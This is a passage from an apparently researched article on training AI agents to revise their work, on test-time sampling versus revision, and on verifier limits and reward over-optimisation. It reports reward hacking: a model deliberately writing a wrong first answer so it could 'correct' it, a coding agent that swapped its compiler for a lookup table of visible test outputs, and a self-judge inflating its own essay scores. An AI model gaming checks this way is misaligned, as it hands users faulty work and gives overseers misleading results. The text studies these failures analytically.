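With λ = 1, an agent that failed a 50-step ALFWorld run but praised every step would earn a reward of 5, while one that succeeded in ten steps and praised each of them would earn only 2. Wang and colleagues therefore keep λ at zero for the first 40 of 100 training steps, while the agent learns to write useful assessments. They raise it to 1 by step 50, hold it there until step 70, and return it to zero by step 80, so that the final stage of training rewards only success in the environment.

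The schedule made a large difference for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, on WebShop:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without assessments | 32.0% |
| Assessments as guidance only | 49.2% |
| Assessments as reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Assessments as reward, never phased out | 53.2% |
| Full schedule | 56.3% |

Most of the gain came from writing an assessment before acting, and the internal reward added 7.1 points. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the assessments raised success on WebShop from 71.9% to 77.3%, and the internal reward added less than a point. Some of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning at each step, regardless of what the assessment concludes.

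In unfamiliar environments, models had to be trained to write the assessments. When the researchers only prompted Qwen3-4B to write them, its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 20.3% to 58.6%, but prompting hardly changed Qwen3-1.7B's success rate on WebShop. Qwen3-1.7B also learned to imitate assessments by a better judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, but subsequent reinforcement learning with them was unstable. The researchers attribute this to a common mismatch between fixed transcripts and the situations that the agent reaches as training changes it.

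### Keeping the benefit without the critic

A critic often helps an agent succeed after a failure, but the agent may fail the same task again once the critic is removed. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) tries to make the improvement permanent. It uses one model as both solver and critic. If the solver fails, the critic writes a critique and the solver tries again. The critic's reward is 1 if the new attempt succeeds, and otherwise equals any improvement in the solver's score. The method compares rewards only within each role, because they mean different things for the solver and the critic.

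The difficulty is that the successful attempt came from a model that had read a critique. ICRL removes the critique c from the prompt and trains the solver on the attempt as if it had received only the task q. To compensate, it multiplies the training signal for each token y by

w = π(y | q) / π(y | q, c),

the probability of that token without the critique divided by its probability with it. This is importance sampling. For any quantity f(y),

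Σ π(y | q, c)·w·f(y) = Σ π(y | q)·f(y),

so the weighted examples count, on average, as if the solver had produced them unaided. ICRL applies the weights token by token and caps them, which makes the correction approximate.

If a critique telling the web agent to go by the date raises the probability of choosing #000000170 from 0.3 to 0.9, the weight is a third. If the probability without the critique were only 0.009, the weight would be 0.01 and the agent would learn almost nothing from the success. ICRL therefore mainly reinforces choices the agent already had a reasonable chance of making. This can still be valuable on long tasks. An agent that must make five such choices succeeds about 0.2% of the time if the probability of each is 0.3, and 59% of the time if it is 0.9. Without the critique, it would rarely produce a complete success to learn from.

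The table shows Qwen3-8B's average scores without a critic. GRPO is ordinary reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. Critique-GRPO is an earlier method that also learns from critiques.

| Training | Agent tasks | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.8 | 75.3 |

Critiques seem to help, but Critique-GRPO had already achieved most of the improvement. ICRL adds between one and two points, reported without error margins, and scored two points lower than Critique-GRPO on HotpotQA. ICRL also produces a useful critic, which Lin and colleagues found comparable to critics with 32 billion parameters.

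A related experiment, *SE-Bench* (2026), had much worse results with reinforcement learning. Models solved programming tasks with documentation in the prompt and then trained on their solutions without it. Supervised fine-tuning transferred the knowledge, but models trained with reinforcement learning scored zero. The cause is still unclear, and documentation differs from a critique because it supplies facts the model has never had. ICRL's weights would also be tiny for such facts. If an agent doesn't know an application's menus, keeping the documentation available is probably safer than relying on the agent to learn from a critic's hints.

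### Manufacturing wrong-to-right examples

An additional problem for vision-language models is that they almost never correct themselves. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) added the word "Wait" to finished answers by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to make it reconsider. Only 0.3% of the answers changed from wrong to right, and 0.2% from right to wrong. Wrong-to-right changes stayed below 1% even when the prompt encouraged correction during reinforcement learning. A reward for correcting errors therefore has few successful corrections to reinforce.

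Octopus creates examples of self-correction by recombining responses that training already produces. For each question, the model writes eight responses, each containing a complete solution, a special marker, and a second complete solution. Octopus then combines every first solution with every second one, which gives 64 pairs. If both solutions are wrong in three responses and both are right in the other five, no response contains a correction, but recombination produces 3 × 5 = 15 wrong-to-right pairs and as many right-to-wrong ones. Octopus keeps the eight original responses and adds eight pairs, chosen to balance good and bad examples.

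Recombining solutions into new pairs saves computation, since generating responses is one of the most compute-intensive parts of training. But the second solution in a recombined pair was a response to a different first solution, so it isn't written to fix the particular error in the one it now follows. The model learns to write a sound solution after a faulty one, which isn't quite the same as learning to find the fault.

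An earlier reward scheme gave 1 for correcting a wrong solution, 0.75 for two right solutions, 0 for two wrong ones and −0.25 for making a right one wrong. After about 200 training steps without recombination, the model began to reason correctly, deliberately state a wrong first answer, and then "correct" it. The scheme gave a single reward to the whole response, including the deliberate mistake. SCoRe's bonus favours corrections far more strongly, but Kumar and colleagues credit each answer only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer earns nothing extra.

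Ding and colleagues solved this by training in two stages. In the first stage, they trained the model with rewards for only the second solution, while a penalty kept first solutions close to those of the starting model. In the second stage, they also used rewards for the first solution, but only on examples where both solutions were right or both were wrong. A wrong first solution is therefore never rewarded for the correction that follows it.

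| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| GSPO, ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 responses per question | 70.7 |
| Octopus without recombined pairs | 67.4 |
| Octopus with randomly recombined pairs | 68.6 |
| Octopus without the first stage | 69.8 |
| Octopus | 71.7 |

Choosing pairs carefully matters more than adding more of them, since random pairs added only 1.2 points. Octopus beats GSPO by only one point but needed 28% less training time per step. Its answers contain two solutions. The model learned this format from 10,000 examples whose second solutions came from a larger model with access to the right answer, but this stage alone raised the average only to 63.4.

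### Partial credit without a judge

Ordinary rewards for right answers can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one. A process reward model could, but running one throughout training is expensive. In *StructReward*, published in August, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, compare the results of individual steps with a stored reference solution instead. A program checks whether each number, formula or short phrase in the model's solution matches a result in the reference, in the right order and without counting any result twice. If F, C, S and K stand for format, correctness, the share of matching steps, and agreement between the last step and the final answer, the reward is

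R = 0.10·F + 0.25·C + 0.75·C·S·(1 + 0.15·K).

A well-formatted, consistent solution in which four of five steps match earns 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 1.15 = 1.04 if its final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, it earns only 0.10, however many steps match. This prevents the model from collecting points for plausible intermediate results. But a valid solution that takes a different route may match no steps and earn only 0.35.

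StructReward also trains the model to judge its own attempts. After each update, the model classifies an attempt as right or wrong, or picks the right one of two. A stronger language model also alters exactly one step of a correct solution, and the model learns to detect and locate the error. This trains the model to find errors much more than Octopus does, but the errors are planted and may be easier to find than the model's own.

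Accuracy rose by 4.0 points on average over the untrained Qwen3-VL models. That comparison includes the effects of ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the gain from learning to find errors is much less certain. Once trained, the model needs neither the reference solutions nor a judge.

### What training changes

The fairest measure of training for revision is its advantage over ordinary training on similar tasks. By that measure the gains are mostly modest:

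| Method | Comparison | Advantage | Still needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | reinforcement learning on single answers, MATH | 2.6 points | a second answer |
| CGI | repeated fine-tuning without a critic | 16.0 points | a separate critic |
| ACT | imitation and reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B | 3.1 points | nothing |
| Self-Guide | reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B | 7.4 points | the agent's own assessments |
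| ICRL | GRPO on agent tasks, Qwen3-8B | 5.0 points | nothing |
| Octopus | GSPO | 1.0 point | a second solution |

CGI has the largest advantage and is the only one of these methods that keeps using a separate critic. However, that critic learned from GPT-4, which had access to expert solutions, so it adds knowledge that the agent lacked, while the other methods rely mainly on what the agent can discover for itself.

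There is little evidence that training makes models much better at finding their errors. SCoRe still left more than 85% of wrong first answers on MATH uncorrected. ACT and ICRL improve the agent's unaided actions, but their tests don't distinguish between making fewer mistakes and recovering from them better. Self-Correction Learning (He et al.) likewise used corrections only to improve first answers. This may not matter to a user, since avoiding a mistake is at least as good as making it and then correcting it. But the ability to find errors matters on long tasks, where even a good agent will eventually make a mistake.

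The results on transfer are encouraging but narrow. A model trained with SCoRe on one set of short programming problems improved on another. ACT raised success in new ALFWorld settings, and comparisons collected with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked for a 4-billion-parameter one. After training only on household tasks, the ACT model scored 53.4% on graduate-level science questions, up from 51.5%, a difference of about four questions. Octopus was trained on questions with images and also improved on text alone. But the agents in these studies were small models in simulated text environments. None of the studies tested whether an agent trained on WebShop would correct itself better on a live shop or a desktop.

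The break-even formula also implies that a critic must raise fewer false alarms to be useful to a better-trained agent. After training with ACT and reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B failed on only 3.8% of the familiar ALFWorld tasks, so a critic that rescued half of those failures would have to disrupt fewer than 2% of the successes to be worth using. On WebShop, where the same training left 57% of tasks unsolved, a critic with the same rescue rate could disrupt up to two thirds of the successes.

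## What more rounds and more samples buy

Developers can also improve an agent's results without training it, by using more computation on each task for extra rounds of revision or for more independent samples that a judge chooses from. A model that starts with a bad approach may keep repairing it, while independent samples are more likely to include a different approach.

### Easy and hard questions

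Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared more rounds of revision with more samples on MATH, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned the model to revise on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They preferred wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit its work rather than start again. As in the STaR data, no sequence showed a right answer being left unchanged, and the model's revisions turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. The system therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the answers in the chain.

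With this selection step, N revisions in a row narrowly beat N independent samples. The best mix of the two depended on the question's difficulty, which the researchers measured by sampling 2,048 answers to each question and counting the right ones. With a budget of 128 answers, one long chain of revisions worked best for easy questions, while harder questions needed several independent chains. This makes sense if the first answer to an easy question usually needs only a local repair. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped very little.

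Snell and colleagues could match best-of-N selection with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 answers instead of 256, by choosing the best mix for each level of difficulty. This figure excludes the computation needed to estimate difficulty, which takes 2,048 samples per question, eight times the larger budget.

### Comparisons with newer models

Later studies disagree about whether revision or independent sampling makes better use of the same number of tokens, partly because they measure different things. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) tested a Qwen3 model with 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per GPQA-Diamond question and found revision 6.6 to 8.9 points more accurate than a majority vote over independent answers. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reports the opposite for QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter model derived from R1, but it compares coverage, the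 share of questions for which at least one attempt is right. Turning all of that coverage into correct answers would require an oracle that always picks a right attempt when there is one. Coverage also probably favours sampling, since successive revisions of one answer tend to resemble each other. Comparing methods at equal token counts, on the other hand, makes revision look more efficient than it is, because each new round has to process a longer text.

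Combining rounds of refinement with parallel sampling seems to work best when the token budget is large. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained for competitive programming scored about 0.49 with rounds of checking and refinement and about 0.45 with parallel generation, using 160,000 tokens each. The gains from refinement then levelled off, but running up to 16 refinement chains in parallel, with up to 7.6 million tokens, raised the score further.

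Parallel drafts can also save time. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) tests a method that writes several drafts at once, condenses them and refines the result. It scored 90.6 on the AIME 2024 maths competition, compared with 90.4 for plain sequential refinement, and both used 442,000 tokens. The parallel method's longest chain of dependent steps was only 172,000 tokens, so a user would get the answer much sooner.

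For some models, extra rounds are hardly worth the extra tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that up to three rounds of self-refinement brought almost no gain for the weakest model it tested, which couldn't correct itself, or for models that already solved nearly everything. Models in between gained a little but used many more tokens.

### Counting the whole bill

Many comparisons leave out the computation used by the judge. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) counts every call, including critiques and selection, and caps both revision and sampling at four times the output allowance of a single answer. The table shows results on 60 hard maths problems for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost reasoning model, with Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

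| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, majority vote over three answers | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, three answers and a choice by the same model | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

Revision cost an extra $2.70 over the whole set and solved two more problems, or $1.35 each. Sampling answers and having a model choose one cost an extra $7.50 and solved six more, or $1.25 each. These samples are too small to show which method is better, and one of the two problems gained by revision had an empty first answer. Qwen3-Next, the only other model tested with both methods, solved one fewer problem with each. Opus solved more problems than any version of Flash and cost less than either form of sampling, although Flash is half price outside peak hours.

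The choice of judge mattered more in programming. Across five models and 100 tasks each, the three sampled programs included a correct one in 457 of 500 cases. When the model that wrote the programs also chose among them, it submitted a correct one in only 376 cases, largely because it often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program whenever that happened raised the total to 437. Running all three programs on each task's public examples and keeping the one that passed the most raised it to 453 and cut costs by 12% to 49%.

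### Agents with more time or more attempts

More rounds have helped agents less. Yang and colleagues had Flash review its own work after every two turns on 160 tasks in simulated apps, and the number it completed fell from 78 to 55. Because Flash couldn't undo its actions, the researchers then had it compare several plans and carry out only the chosen one, and it completed 81 or 82 tasks.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, extended runs by telling the agent to keep working whenever it tried to stop. Success usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. For example, Qwen3-235B improved on search tasks only until its history reached 112,000 tokens. Verdicts from GPT-5, a stronger model, raised success, most clearly on coding tasks, but it still levelled off or fell afterwards. Some of the decline may be due to chance, because each longer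 run started from scratch and could take a different route.

With four independent attempts per task, the same agents succeeded at least once on about 50% more tasks than with a single attempt. But they often failed to pick the successful attempt. Li and colleagues suggest that models judge their own attempts better than GPT-5 does because they are familiar with those attempts. Their test of self-judgement covers only correct attempts, though, so a model that approved everything it produced would get a perfect score.

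Sampling works better when a program can score every attempt. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (November 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues ran 100 agents on each of 12 long tasks of this kind, including formal proofs and fast code for graphics processors. The agents worked separately, in ten teams of ten, or in one team of 100. The teams of ten beat the separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat the large team on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

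A simple model explains why. Collaboration raises the mean score, while selecting the best of several scores adds more when the scores are more spread out. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of ten averages about μ + 1.5σ and the best of 100 about μ + 2.5σ. Suppose σ is 10 and the mean score is 50 for a lone agent, 62 for a team of ten and 70 for a team of 100. With 100 agents in total, the best lone agent then averages about 75, the best of the ten small teams about 77, and the single large team 70.

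### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

That selection assumes a trustworthy score. Let p now be the probability that a single candidate is correct (in the earlier arithmetic, p was the share of failures). The verifier accepts right candidates at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. A share pt of all candidates is then right and accepted, while a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted, so an accepted answer is correct with probability

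pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula. More samples make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more reliable. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a right answer when the system draws N candidates and picks at random among those accepted:

S_N = (pt/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pt + (1 − p)f.

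With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the results are:

| Candidates | At least one right, p = 0.3 | Right one submitted, p = 0.3 | At least one right, p = 0.05 | Right one submitted, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 23% | 17% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 40% | 25% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 79% | 92% | 32% |

On the harder task, 50 attempts almost always include a right answer, but the system submits a wrong one about two thirds of the time. These error rates aren't pessimistic for agents, since the best judge of whole trajectories that Sun and colleagues tested in July 2026 accepted 11.1% of failed runs.

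The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, here 9. At p = 0.05, the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, so an accepted answer has a 32% chance of being right. That chance would rise to only 34% if the verifier never rejected a right answer, but to 83% if it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%. A developer who plans to draw many samples should therefore reduce false acceptances first.

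Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the effect with real programs. They used a benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier, then used a much larger set of tests to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and some weak models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer even with unlimited samples.

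They also penalized wrong programs. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses c, submitting an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). At c = 4 that is 80%, so even the 79% in the example above falls short. In their experiments with this penalty, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted. Models solve easy tasks within a few tries, and on the remaining tasks, a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

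Iyengar found that f, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, rises as the generator improves. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an older model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as the generator improves. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the tests accept every right program, a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with f = 0.31. Accepted answers are then right 88% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. A developer who upgrades the agent should still measure f again, because it may have risen.

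Collecting more verdicts on each candidate helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen model in a pool of eight language models. On MATH-500, the majority accepted slightly more right answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but more wrong ones too (53.4%, up from 50.7%). The acceptance rate rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so the ceiling for the pooled answers fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. On GPQA, the judges' errors differed more, and using nine verdicts raised the success rate with 64 candidates by 4.8 points.

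A strict verifier can also worsen results when the system makes only one attempt. In a test with one attempt per software issue, filtering patches through a language model lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system rejected some correct patches and had no others to submit.

### Over-optimisation

The ceiling on accuracy stays fixed only if f, the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer, stays fixed. Revision can raise p, the chance that an answer is right, by telling the agent what to fix, but it can also raise f by teaching the agent to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. If p stays at 0.3 and f rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 79% to 49%. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates has a similar effect, because the top candidates include those whose scores are most inflated.

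*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when answers are optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell.

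They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original distributions of answers. For best-of-n selection this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold scores followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero gives α − 2βd = 0, so true quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 samples, where the gain is 1.00. Ten samples already give 0.83, and 60,000 samples give only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

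Random error in the scores cannot explain the whole curve. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the true quality expected at a given score rises in proportion to

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

The fall in gold scores means some high-scoring answers have features the reward model wrongly rewards. Without such features, more selection would bring smaller gains than the score suggests, but never a loss. Snell and colleagues saw these features when they used a process reward model to guide beam search, which repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions. Some solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others shrank to one or two steps. On easy questions, accuracy fell as the search budget grew.

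Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. A penalty for moving away from the original model only stopped the optimisation earlier and didn't improve quality at the same distance from that model, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, and that correcting for answer length didn't help.

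Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Optimisation beyond K ≈ log M does not improve true quality and may reduce it. In this theory, raising the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M and so raises the highest possible gain by about 41%. For best-of-n selection, K is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of samples should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The experiments, which again used a large model in place of people, fit the square-root law closely.

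### Essays that please only their judge

Over-optimisation doesn't require training or thousands of samples. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model act as both author and judge of college application essays, starting with 23 essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three human annotators then scored each version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

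With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the rewritten essays much higher than the annotators did, and in the last round the annotators' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. When the same model scored each essay with the same rubric but without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the annotators', so the conversation seems to have inflated the judge's scores. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the annotators and the judge.

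The gap was clear when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. This supports giving a critic a fresh context, though the evidence is limited because each arrangement had only 23 series of essays. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and the human scores of its later essays rose. The size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

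### Coding agents and the tests they can see

For a coding agent, the judge is often a set of tests that the agent can run as often as it likes. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, published in May, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one joins them, groups the rows and filters the groups in a single query. The gap is

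Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gap was often large, at 43 to 48 points for Claude Code depending on the search strategy. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

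In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It first produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher.

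Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which is too strong, because combining features is also harder than building them separately. A loop that stops when the visible tests pass will return faulty code whether the agent cheated or overlooked something.

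An appendix reports an earlier, separate study of small optimisation tasks. Agents tried to speed up short graphics-processor programs from KernelBench, and the researchers checked whether training a whole model also got faster. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster on its own but the full training run didn't. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, 46.8% of the optimisations improved the visible score but not the hidden one. The gap between visible and real success on KernelBench widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This measure also includes genuine speed-ups too small to matter in a full training run.

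### Where long loops succeed

Long loops have had their strongest successes in mathematics. If an agent writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles because they accept no invalid proofs (f = 0). The accepted-answer formula then gives 100% however small p is, so each further attempt can only help, and a rejected proof uses only computation.

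Proofs in ordinary language need a learned judge, which developers can train to be strict. DeepSeekMath-V2, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025, has a verifier trained to list the flaws in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. A second check, meta-verification, tests whether the listed flaws are real, which discourages the verifier from inventing faults. Reinforcement learning trains the proof writer to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them. At its largest compute budget, the system keeps a pool of proofs, checks each one 64 times and refines the best for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

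Demanding that all 64 checks pass removes many accidental acceptances, but not a flaw that the verifier overlooks every time.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, from early 2026, generates, verifies and revises proofs in ordinary language, and it solved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It worked through 700 of his problems listed as open, and experts could clearly grade 200 of the solutions that passed its own checks. They found that 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős clearly hadn't meant, and only 13 answered the question as intended. Even a fairly strict verifier could produce this result when right answers are very rare. If one attempt in 200 is right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 6.5% of wrong ones (f = 0.065), only 6.5% of the accepted answers are right. Aletheia's output was still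 useful because mathematicians could read the 200 solutions and discard the bad ones.

The checkers differ in what they can examine and in the errors they leave:

| Checker | What it examines | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | the complete formal proof | the formal statement may not express the intended question |
| Program tests | the program's behaviour on chosen inputs | untested inputs and combinations |
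| Trained proof verifier | the complete written proof | flaws the verifier consistently overlooks |
| Learned judge of web tasks | some screenshots and the agent's own record | all of these, plus changes on the server that no screenshot shows |

A proof or program can be checked again without changing anything. A web agent that has placed an order can't repeat the attempt so that a judge can check it, and the page needed to judge the result may never have appeared on the screen. If the task is to find the cost of the latest cancelled order, a script that sorts the shop's records by date could strictly check the answer. But someone would have to write a script for every task, and users normally can't query a shop's database.

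### Which safeguards have been tested

More comprehensive tests had mixed results for coding agents in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 to 9 points. On the C compiler task it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands in tightly connected code. Better tests can reveal what an agent has missed, but the agent must still be capable of building it.

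In the earlier kernel study, the researchers also had agents review their own history for signs of exploiting the benchmark. Without these reviews, 78.5% of KernelBench optimisations had only apparent gains. The share fell to 61.5% when a review followed each step with a probability of 0.15, but it was 81.6% at a probability of 0.1 and 79.9% at 0.2. Only the middle value helped, for no obvious reason, so chance may explain much of the difference. Reviews after every improvement in the visible score lowered the share to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

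Recalibrating the threshold has better support, but it applies only to judges that give scores, since pass/fail tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared wrong answers by two Llama models on MATH-500. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did.

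Stopping early saves computation and limits how long the agent can optimise against the judge. If the system would otherwise pick at random among accepted answers, it loses nothing by taking the first one. Iyengar found that this saved 5% to 25% of the computation on programming problems at about the same success rate. But stopping early doesn't raise the highest success rate the system can reach. A developer can measure that limit only with checks that the loop never uses, because a worse program can score higher on the visible tests, as the lookup table did against the real compiler.
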